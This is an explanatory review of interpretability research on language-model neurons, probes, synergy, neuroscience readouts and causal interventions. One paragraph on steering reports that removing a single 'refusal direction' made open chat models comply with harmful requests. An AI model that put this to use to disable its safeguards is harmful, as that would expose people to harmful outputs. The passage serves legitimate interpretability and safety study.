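Language models also seem to store facts redundantly. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues) describes different sets of neurons that can store the same fact, and each set also helps store other facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg) examines layers instead of neurons and finds that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B have several equivalent paths for computing the same fact. If ablating one neuron doesn't remove a fact, that is therefore weak evidence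 that the neuron plays no part in it.

Facts can also be spread over neurons that are not fully redundant. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several neurons linked to a type of fact contribute together, and that no single neuron fully encodes any one fact. Switching off the neurons for one type of fact sometimes improved the model's recall of another.

Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In such cases, describing neurons one at a time can still work, even though ablating them one at a time doesn't make the model get the fact wrong.

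Neuron circuits may vary more from one example to the next than a single diagram suggests. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit. When the circuits were built from whole MLP blocks and attention heads instead, the units shared this widely made up 78 to 89 percent, depending on the attribution method.

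Ablating the few recurring neurons still usually damaged their own task much more than ablating another task's neurons did, whereas the circuits of larger components were hardly task-specific. Redundancy could explain some of the variation, because different examples might rely on different members of the same group. Some may also come from the tracing methods, since integrated gradients and RelP found neuron circuits for the same task that shared only 16 percent of their combined members.

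### Whether a neuron circuit is a joint explanation

A circuit of 100 separately described neurons is partly a single-neuron explanation and partly a joint one. Each description comes from one neuron's activations and effects, but researchers choose the neurons for their effect on one output, connect them to each other, and test them together.

The tests of faithfulness also don't involve the descriptions. Arora et al. and Shilov et al. kept the real activations of the chosen neurons and ablated the others. A faithfulness of 1 therefore shows that those 100 neurons are enough to produce the behavior, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are enough to explain it. The experiment with the Texas group is better evidence about descriptions, since the researchers used the descriptions to predict what changing the group would do.

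Accurate descriptions of individual neurons can still leave out how the neurons combine. All six neurons in the "an" group could have the description "active after 'an' and favors words that start with a vowel". This description would be accurate whether one neuron was enough, as in the capped sum, or all six were necessary, as in the product.

Neuron circuits are therefore best understood as explanations of how neurons work together. Their success is evidence that neurons are good units for explaining at least simple behaviors, and that researchers don't always need to learn new units first. It isn't evidence that researchers can understand each neuron separately and then add up the results.

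A direct test would replace the activations of every neuron in a circuit at once with those predicted from the neurons' descriptions, and measure how much of the behavior remains. The 73 percent that Tigges and colleagues report comes from testing descriptions of individual neurons. If a whole circuit ran on predicted activations, the errors could cancel out in a redundant group like the one for "an", but one poor description could break the behavior in a group like the one for copying.

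## Information that a weighted sum of neurons does not recover

A linear probe on a whole layer can recover information lost by reading one neuron at a time, but it can still miss a variable that depends on how neurons interact, such as the exclusive-or of two neurons.

So far, researchers have found little information in language models that only a nonlinear readout of a whole layer can recover. They have found features that need several dimensions, but linear probes can usually read these too. When linear and nonlinear probes are both trained on the whole vector, the nonlinear ones score only slightly higher, if at all. Researchers have measured synergy most directly in attention heads, and little can be inferred from those measurements about MLP neurons.

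### A clock in two coordinates

Some features need more than one number. Suppose a model represents the hour h on a twelve-hour clock with two coordinates:

c = cos(2πh / 12)

s = sin(2πh / 12)

| Hour | c | s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 |

3 and 9 o'clock have the same cosine, and 12 and 6 o'clock have the same sine, but the two coordinates together identify every hour. If all twelve hours are equally likely, identifying the hour takes 3.58 bits. The cosine narrows the hour to two possibilities, or to one at 12 and 6, so it carries 2.75 bits. The sine carries the same amount, so reading only one coordinate loses 0.83 bits. The separate contributions add up to 5.50 bits, which is 1.92 bits more than the two coordinates carry together, so the net synergy is −1.92 bits.

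A linear probe on both coordinates loses nothing. For each candidate hour k, it can compute

score(k) = c cos(2πk / 12) + s sin(2πk / 12) = cos(2π(h − k) / 12)

At 3 o'clock, the score is 1 for k = 3, 0.87 for k = 2 and k = 4, and −1 for k = 9. The highest of the twelve weighted sums always gives the right hour.

A linear probe fails on some properties of the hour, such as whether it is odd or even. A threshold on a weighted sum of c and s divides the clock face with a straight line, but odd and even hours alternate around the face, so the best line classifies only 7 of the 12 hours correctly. A third coordinate that is 1 for even hours and −1 for odd ones would let a linear probe classify all 12.

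### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need several dimensions. They excluded a feature if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, a place's latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two one-dimensional features. The clock counts as one two-dimensional feature, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

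A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a multidimensional feature with many latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by direction and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found three that arranged items in order around a circle: one for the days of the week, one for the months, and one for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

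Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They don't know why they found so few other features of this kind.

The circle may also not represent times between days. If it worked like a dial, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would represent a time such as midnight. Engels and colleagues found weak evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases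 such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far. Moving a day's representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. The representation moved toward the center and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. If so, seven weighted sums, one per day, recover nearly everything the circle represents. The researchers caution that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not hold for quantities that vary continuously.

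### Position in a line of text

The number of characters since the last line break is a better candidate for a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to break lines in fixed-width text. A single weighted sum of the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number, explaining 98.5 percent of its variance.

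The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a curve that twists through about six dimensions, although that score suggests a single direction. When the researchers replaced the model's position in this space with the position for another count, its prediction about whether to break the line changed. They explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighboring counts too hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would waste capacity.

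The model also has to compare the space left in the line with the length of the next word. One test sentence, with a limit of 50 characters per line, has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In a simplified version, each quantity has one coordinate, r for the number of characters left and ℓ for the length of the next word. The word doesn't fit if the weighted sum ℓ − r is positive. A representation that kept only r + ℓ wouldn't be enough to determine whether the word fits, because a six-letter word with three characters left gives the same total as a three-letter word with six left.

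A linear probe can therefore score well on a curved representation, even if the model doesn't use a single direction. The curve matters for descriptions of single units mainly because each of the ten sparse features for the count covers only part of the curve.

### Addition with 28 neurons

The clearest example at the level of MLP neurons comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The circle for the answer month appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum in layer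 18.

In layer 18, 28 of the 14,336 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to computing the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent, and most of the new errors were on problems where both numbers were large.

Each of the 28 neurons activates periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane in the residual stream, where their combined output points to the sum's place on a circle, like the hand of a clock. For 18 + 4, the groups narrow down the answer as follows:

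| Period | Sums that fit |
|---|---|
| 2 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |
| 50 | 22, 72, 122, … |
| 100 | 22, 122, … |

The period of 100 would in principle be enough for sums up to 100, but it places neighboring sums only 3.6 degrees apart on its circle. The period of 2 places neighboring sums, such as 21 and 22, on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to answers next to the correct one, such as 21 or 23 when the sum was 22.

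A researcher could describe each of these neurons quite accurately by its period and the sums that activate it most. No single neuron identifies the sum, but linear probes recover its place on all six circles. Reading the whole group with weighted sums therefore loses much less information than reading one neuron.

The interaction lies in how the neurons compute the sum. If a and b are the angles for the two numbers on one of these circles, then

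cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side contains products, so no weighted sum of the separate sines and cosines can replace it. A gated neuron can compute a product because it multiplies two numbers that come from different input weights. On questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one set of weights to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps. In one neuron, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

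For a period of 2, this calculation is exclusive-or, since a sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other is even. The neurons turn an interaction between two inputs into an output that later layers can recover with a weighted sum. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and only questions that involve addition, so other models may do this differently.

### How extra neurons make an interaction linear

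One extra neuron is enough to make exclusive-or linear. Let x₁ and x₂ be fair bits, and add a neuron that is active only when both are 1:

x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The exclusive-or is then a weighted sum of all three:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

When both bits are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should. The extra neuron removes the linear-readout loss but leaves most of the single-unit loss. Alone, x₃ carries 0.31 bits about y, and x₁ and x₂ each carry none, so the best single neuron still misses 0.69 bits.

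Cells in the brain can do the same job. Some respond to several task variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. This helps only if the mixing is nonlinear. A cell that responds to x₁ + x₂ adds nothing beyond a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, whereas a cell like x₃ adds a new dimension. With enough nonlinearly mixed cells, another cell can pick out almost any combination of the variables by weighting its inputs.

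Having more neurons also helps a weighted sum separate patterns of activity. With n neurons, a linear threshold can divide n + 1 patterns into two classes in every possible way, provided that no pattern is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1). For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that means up to 14,337 patterns. The same flexibility lets a probe overfit, so an interaction counts as linearly readable only if the probe also works on new examples.

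### Exclusive-or in real activations

A model doesn't make every interaction linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy.

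Color is in effect the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. The model had the information about color, since color can be worked out from the disc's owner and whose turn it is. A researcher who tested only for black and white would have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly or not very well. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity is therefore well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

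By contrast, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) found that Llama 2 13B represents some interactions linearly for no obvious reason. Marks put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Linear probes on layer 14 could detect whether the speaker was Alice and whether the statement contained "not", and could detect the exclusive-or of the two almost perfectly.

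A threshold on the two simple features can score at most 75 percent on the exclusive-or. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes could still read the two simple features but no longer scored above 75 percent on the exclusive-or, so the size of the layer alone doesn't explain the result.

Commenters who tried to reproduce the finding had mixed results. One used product reviews and a different model, and got above 90 percent accuracy on the simple features but at most 75 percent on their exclusive-or, though they had low confidence in this result. Others, using Pythia 70M, got above 75 percent on the exclusive-or only in the last layer and at one stage of training. The evidence that language models represent arbitrary interactions between features linearly is therefore much weaker than Marks's experiments suggest.

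A likely explanation for the cases that do work is interference. A model may compute feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, for example because some of the same attention heads contribute to both. Suppose the activations are (A, B, 0.2AB), where the small third coordinate is a side effect. Then

A + B − 2AB = first coordinate + second coordinate − 10 × third coordinate

A linear probe can now read the exclusive-or, but only by putting a large weight on the third coordinate, where the signal is faint. An error of 0.1 in that coordinate changes the probe's output by 1, which is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

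*Compressed Computation* (2025) found the same imbalance in a toy network that computes logical ANDs. Both a basic feature and its exclusive-or with another feature were readable from the network, but the weight vector for the exclusive-or was about 2.4 times as long. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they train a probe, so training will tend to favor the basic feature.

That preference affects whether probes work on new data. If B is absent from all the training examples, A and the exclusive-or of A and B are identical there, so a probe could learn either one or a mixture. When B is present, they have opposite values. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained only on statements by Alice worked well on statements by Bob, but transfer from ordinary statements to negated ones was less successful. A probe that seems to detect one feature may therefore depend partly on that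 feature's interaction with another that never varied during training.

### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

Researchers can also look for interactions by giving a linear and a nonlinear probe the same activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that extends the weighted sum with products of the activations zᵢ:

score = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, this formula gives the exclusive-or. But it needs a separate weight for each pair of neurons, and a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs. Most comparisons instead use a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn some interactions without a weight for every pair.

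In the widest comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and for the underlying word, such as "walk" for "walked". For inflection in English, linear probes were about 90 to 100 percent accurate in every layer, and nonlinear probes followed the same pattern. For the underlying word, nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate than linear ones at most depths, but they were also less selective, so some of their advantage probably came from memorizing words.

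The gains are also small for harder variables. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested whether probes could separate true from false medical answers in four models. *MedProb* (2026) tested questions about medical images in two models that process images and text.

| Task | Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
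| Truth of medical answers | Average of four models | AUC 0.741 | AUC 0.763 |
| Questions about medical images | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 81.3% correct | 80.9% correct |
| Questions about medical images | Qwen3-VL 8B | 81.4% correct | 81.6% correct |

In the medical text study, the average gain was somewhat larger, 0.037, on facts that the probes hadn't seen. Only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style showed a gain clearly beyond the margin of error. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) likewise found that nonlinear probes were rarely much better than linear ones at detecting false answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. When trained on few examples, they were sometimes far worse, probably because they overfitted.

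Even a clear gain from a nonlinear probe wouldn't prove that neurons interact. For example, a probe could use the Llama neuron with opposite signs for the Pacific Northwest and "east coast" to detect whether either topic is present. It would need the size of the activation without its sign, which is a nonlinear function of a single neuron. A nonlinear probe could therefore beat a linear one without using any combination of neurons.

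A nonlinear probe that gains little over a linear one on a whole vector may still gain a lot on a few of its neurons. A linear probe can't compute the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ from those two neurons alone, but it can if it also has a neuron x₃ that encodes their interaction. Researchers who pick a handful of neurons might leave out such a neuron. Small nonlinear probes may also miss complicated interactions, especially with little data. All these comparisons test only variables that researchers chose in advance, so they can't measure how much information a layer holds in interactions overall.

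### Interactions that sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders allow a test that doesn't require choosing a variable. If the model adds information when two features occur together, that information may end up in the autoencoder's error. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B and tried to predict its error from the latents. One part of the predictor used weighted sums of latents, and another used products of pairs of latents.

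Weighted sums and products together removed 23.4 percent of the error, but the products accounted for only 4.5 percent of that improvement, or about 1 percent of the original error. The rest came from the weighted sums, which a larger or better-trained autoencoder might have captured anyway.

Claflin then trained all the parts together and measured how far the model's predictions changed, as KL divergence, when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The weighted sums alone reduced this divergence by 50.9 percent, and the products alone reduced it by 8.6 percent. Both together reduced it by 51.9 percent, so adding the products to the weighted sums gained only one percentage point.

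Claflin interprets the products as meaningful combinations of features. In one experiment, changing a unit built from them affected formal and informal emotional words differently, a difference that adding the separate effects of formality and emotion wouldn't predict. Such interactions may well matter for particular outputs, but in this model they explain little of the total. The method also covers only products of latents the autoencoder has learned. *PolySAE* (2026) includes products of two and three latents directly in the reconstruction and limits their number by first compressing the latents into a smaller space.

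### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy itself, but between attention heads instead of neurons. While a model wrote its answers, they estimated how much information the current activity of two heads carried about their later activity, and how much of that information was available only from both heads together. For each head, they averaged the results over all pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

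Attention heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers were the most redundant. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia 1B, it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The researchers also added random noise to the heads' weights. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads. In another experiment, they trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half led to higher scores than training the more redundant half, but with supervised training on worked solutions there was no significant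 difference.

These results show that the ranking picks out heads that matter for mathematics, but not that the heads matter because of synergy. Middle layers may be more important for other reasons, and comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations. The ranking is also relative, so some heads will rank highest even if there is very little synergy anywhere in the model.

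The definition of synergy makes the results harder still to interpret. Riedl and Rosas explain that the method sets the redundancy of two units equal to the smaller of the amounts of information they carry separately. For a simple pair of units and a variable S, the four-part decomposition then gives

synergistic = I(S; R₁, R₂) − max[I(S; R₁), I(S; R₂)]

This measure of synergy equals the information lost by reading only the better unit. If two units each copy a different one of two independent fair bits, they get 1 bit of synergy, even though a linear probe can read both bits. The version for activity over time is more complicated, but it uses the same rule for redundancy. High synergy between heads is therefore not evidence that a weighted sum would miss information.

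The measurements also cover only pairs of heads and use only the norm of each head's output. If a head switched from writing "France" to writing "Spain" into the residual stream with the same strength, its recorded activity wouldn't change.

Attention heads differ from neurons because each head outputs a vector instead of one number. Riedl and Rosas cite work on other artificial networks in which tasks that combine several inputs depend on synergistic neurons, but the language-model results they discuss concern heads and experts. A comparable study of MLP neurons would need to keep the sign of each activation and measure information about a specific variable. The 28 addition neurons would be a good place to start, because researchers already know what these neurons compute together and could compare their synergy with what a linear probe recovers.

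## Whether decodable information is used

A probe can show that neurons carry information about a variable, but not that later processing uses it. Activity in MT, a visual area of the brain that responds to motion, affects what an animal decides and how its eyes move. The evidence is consistent with the brain weighting each cell's activity by the motion that cell responds to most, but it doesn't show whether the brain also uses the exact pattern of spikes.

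In a language model, later layers receive neuron activations through weighted sums. These sums can weight each neuron differently, unlike a pooled count, but they can't distinguish every pattern that a probe on the neurons can. To find out which information the model uses, researchers have to change that information and check how the output changes.

### MT activity and an animal's choices

In *Combinatorial coding in neural populations*, Osborne and colleagues write that they don't know whether the cortex uses the extra information in patterns. Other researchers have looked for links between MT activity and behavior by repeating a stimulus and testing whether a cell's random fluctuations predict the animal's response.

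Britten, Newsome and colleagues, in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded 299 MT cells in four macaques. The animals judged whether dots were moving in the cell's preferred direction or the opposite one, and the motion was often so weak that their answers to the same stimulus varied. For each cell, the researchers calculated a choice probability, which is the chance that the cell fired more on a trial when the animal chose the preferred direction than on a trial with the same stimulus when it chose the opposite. A value of 0.5 means the cell's firing was unrelated to the animal's choice, and 1 means the relation was perfect.

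The average choice probability was about 0.55, and cells fired about 7 percent more when the animal chose their preferred direction. Britten and colleagues concluded that the brain probably pools signals from many cells. In a simple model where the choice depends on the sum of N independent and equally variable cells, each cell's correlation with that sum is 1/√N. If responses follow a bell curve, a choice probability of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, so N would be about 80.

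Real MT cells aren't independent, so 80 isn't an estimate of the true number. Because they share noise, a cell can also predict the choice without contributing to it, by fluctuating together with cells that do.

Some choice signals in MT arrive too late to influence the choice. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, researchers made either the early or the late part of a one-second stimulus more informative, and the monkeys changed which part they relied on. The choice signal always lagged behind the motion that mattered most to the decision, and a separate choice signal appeared after the stimulus ended.

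Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, separated causes from correlates by injecting a drug that stops cells from spiking. Silencing part of the visual area MT in two macaques made them worse at judging motion, so MT's spikes contribute to these judgments. The researchers also recorded local field potentials, voltage fluctuations that reflect the activity of many cells and persist without local spikes.

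| Frequency of the signal | Choice probability before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| 30–70 Hz | 0.517 | 0.518 |

The slower signal predicted the choice just as well when the local cells could no longer send spikes to the rest of the brain. So it can't reflect those cells' influence on the choice, even though a decoder could use it to predict what the animal would do. Both effects are small, but the difference between them is clear.

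### Electrical stimulation

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) excited MT cells with weak currents while two macaques judged the direction of moving dots. At 15 of 20 sites, the current made the animals choose the cells' preferred direction more often. The effect on their choices was like making an additional 13.7 percent of the dots move in that direction for one animal, and 27.7 percent for the other.

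The animals still chose the opposite direction on about a third of the stimulated trials, but took an average of 44 and 58 ms longer. The extra spikes had apparently counted as evidence against the animals' choice. Ditterich and colleagues propose that the brain subtracts the activity of cells tuned to one direction from that of cells tuned to the other, and adds up the difference over time until it reaches a threshold.

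This readout lies between a pooled count and a full word. Suppose cells 1 and 2 prefer leftward motion and cells 3 and 4 prefer rightward motion. The brain would compute

n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄

The readout gives 2 for the word 1100 and −2 for 0011, whereas a pooled count gives 2 for both. But the readout gives 1 for both 1000 and 0100, so it doesn't show which of the two leftward cells fired. All the cells in the artificial MT populations preferred the same direction, so a readout of this kind would pool them all and lose the extra information in their words.

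Stimulation is a poor test of whether the brain loses that information, because the current simultaneously excites many neighboring cells that respond to similar stimuli. Stimulation therefore can't show what would happen if one cell fired and the others didn't.

Decoding can, however, show that two brain areas use the same information differently. In a study by Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025), *Linking neural population formatting to function*, two monkeys reported a direction of motion by looking at a point on a ring, and some answers earned more juice than others. The researchers could decode both the motion and the reward from MT and from a prefrontal area involved in decisions. The two variables occupied separate dimensions of the population's activity in MT but overlapping dimensions in the prefrontal area.

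When Ruff and colleagues stimulated the visual area MT, the animals chose a direction between the true motion and the direction the stimulated cells preferred. When they stimulated the prefrontal area, the animals chose one of those two directions, never one in between. The researchers conclude that decoding a variable from a population of neurons implies little about what that population contributes to behavior.

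### Eye movements that follow a target

Pursuit eye movements provide more information about the readout than a choice between two answers does, because the eyes have to match a particular speed and direction. Hohl, Chaisanguanthum and Lisberger (2013), in *Sensory Population Decoding for Visually Guided Movements*, recorded 104 MT cells in two monkeys and compared each cell's firing with the speed of the eyes 60 ms later. The average correlation was 0.1 when the target moved within 90 degrees of the cell's preferred direction, and −0.03 when it moved closer to the opposite direction. Among the decoders they simulated, the one that best matched the data gave opposite signs to cells with opposite preferences and divided the result by the total activity of a separate group of cells.

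Behling and Lisberger (2023), in *A sensory-motor decoder that transforms neural responses in extrastriate area MT*, recorded 203 cells and estimated the target's speed as

speed = 2^( Σ rᵢ log₂ sᵢ / (ε + Σ rᵢ) )

Here sᵢ is the speed that cell i prefers, rᵢ is its response after accounting for the opposite direction, and ε is a constant that keeps the estimate stable when firing is low. Suppose a cell that prefers 4 degrees per second has a response of 1, and a cell that prefers 16 has a response of 3. Without ε, the exponent is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 3.5, so the estimate is 11.3 degrees per second. If the responses swap, the estimate drops to 5.7, although the total response is still 4.

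The neurons' total activity also mattered. When fewer dots moved together, MT responses became weaker and the monkeys' eyes started to move more slowly, even though the population's activity still peaked at the right speed. Behling and Lisberger could reproduce this effect by multiplying the speed estimate by a factor based on the overall strength of the response. The brain may therefore use a weighted combination to estimate speed and something like a pooled count to decide how strongly to respond.

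In all these models, two cells with the same preferences are interchangeable. This fits *A simple linear readout of MT supports motion direction-discrimination performance*, where simple decoders could match the animals' performance. But that match doesn't prove that the brain uses a simple decoder. None of these studies tested whether 8 ms words predict behavior better than counts. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* found that recordings from the primary visual cortex were consistent with a nearly optimal nonlinear readout.

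A better test would measure only the information that influences behavior. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) gives the example of a cell whose spike times differ between a picture of a lion and one of a chameleon. If the animal decides only by counting the cell's spikes, it never uses the information in their timing. Intersection information, which the software toolbox *MINT* computes, measures only the information about the stimulus that is also information about the animal's choice. Researchers could record many MT cells at once during a task and compare this quantity for words and pooled counts. A clear advantage for words would suggest that the brain uses the patterns, though a correlation could not prove it.

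### How later layers read neurons

In a language model, researchers can work out the readout from the weights. Each neuron i in an MLP block writes its activation times its output vector, aᵢwᵢ, into the residual stream. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer has input weights r. What it receives from the earlier block is

r · (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ) = a₁(r · w₁) + a₂(r · w₂) + … + aₙ(r · wₙ)

A later neuron with input weights r receives a weighted sum of the activations, in which neuron i, with output vector wᵢ, has the weight r · wᵢ. This sum is a pooled count only if all those weights are equal. For two neurons with opposite preferences, output vectors of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and input weights of (1, 0) give a₁ − a₂, the difference that a pooled count misses. Attention blocks and the final matrix that scores possible next tokens read the stream in the same way. Normalization comes first,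 but it mainly rescales the whole vector, so the neurons' relative weights stay the same.

Later layers can therefore read in a single step the information that a linear probe could read from the residual stream. They don't need a special mechanism to combine neurons.

However, a linear probe on the neurons themselves can read more than that. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates. A later neuron has one input weight per coordinate, so it can't give all 14,336 earlier neurons whatever weights would be useful. Suppose that three neurons write to a stream with two coordinates:

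| Neuron | Output vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) |

If neurons 1 and 2 each have activation 1, together they write (1, 1). If only neuron 3 is active, it also writes (1, 1). A probe on the three activations can distinguish these cases, but later layers can't distinguish them from this block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's activations can change along at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 independent directions without changing what the block writes.

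Part of the joint information in MLP neurons may therefore disappear at the next step, and an explanation can omit that part without missing anything about the model's behavior. Probing both the neurons and the block's output would show how much of the information remains.

Using an interaction such as exclusive-or takes a further nonlinearity, which a later MLP block can supply. Attention can also multiply two readings of the stream. After the last MLP block, the model only normalizes the stream and computes one weighted sum per possible token, so it can make little use of an interaction that earlier neurons haven't already made linearly readable.

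### Removing, swapping and steering

Information that later layers could read may still have no effect, because their weights may ignore it. To test this, researchers change the activations along a direction v of length 1 and let the model continue. They can do this in three ways:

- **Removal:** x′ = x − (v · x)v
- **Swapping:** x′ = x + (v · x_source − v · x)v
- **Steering:** x′ = x + αv

Let v be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (2, 1), so that v · x = 2. Removing the component along v gives (0.8, −0.6). Replacing it with the component from another input, say 5, gives (3.8, 3.4), which differs from x only along v. Steering with α = 3 gives the same vector here, but it adds 3 to the component on every input.

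Removal tests whether the model needs the information, and swapping tests whether a different value changes the output as it should. If v represents a city's country, replacing France with Spain should change the predicted capital from Paris to Madrid. Swapping several directions at once is called swapping a subspace. Steering shows only that a direction can affect the output, and a large α may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

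Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report a well-known success in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models, they found a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By contrast, judging by its title, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* found that steering didn't fix the failures in medical answers that a probe could detect. A failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, because a different direction or layer might have worked.

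### Two kinds of grammatical information in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) found that one decodable variable mattered in BERT and another didn't. BERT is an older language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

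| | Part of speech | End of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before removal | 92% | 83% |
| BERT's accuracy at predicting the word | 94% | 94% |
| After removing random directions | 90% | 94% |
| After removing the property | 62% | 94% |

BERT's accuracy was high because it could see the word it had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information lowered that accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than the control did. Removing information about phrase endings did not lower it, although a probe could decode them well. The probes' scores alone gave little reason to expect such different results.

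This experiment shows only that BERT didn't use linearly readable information about phrase endings in this task. BERT might use that information for something else, and a nonlinear probe might still find it after the removal. The control is also imperfect, because directions chosen by a probe may hold more information of all kinds than random directions do. In earlier layers, redundancy can also hide the effect of removing information, as it does when researchers ablate single neurons.

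### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A successful swap can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that changing a direction can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, which respond to an input x with the activations

(a₁, a₂, a₃) = (x, 0, x)

and that the output is 2a₂ + a₃. The output is then always x, and all of it comes from neuron 3. Neuron 1 carries the information but has no effect. Neuron 2 could have a large effect but is always silent.

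Now suppose we swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes neurons 1 and 2. If x is 1 and the other input is 5, the swap adds 2 to both neurons and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the model stores x. But the output changed because the swap used the difference between the inputs in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2.

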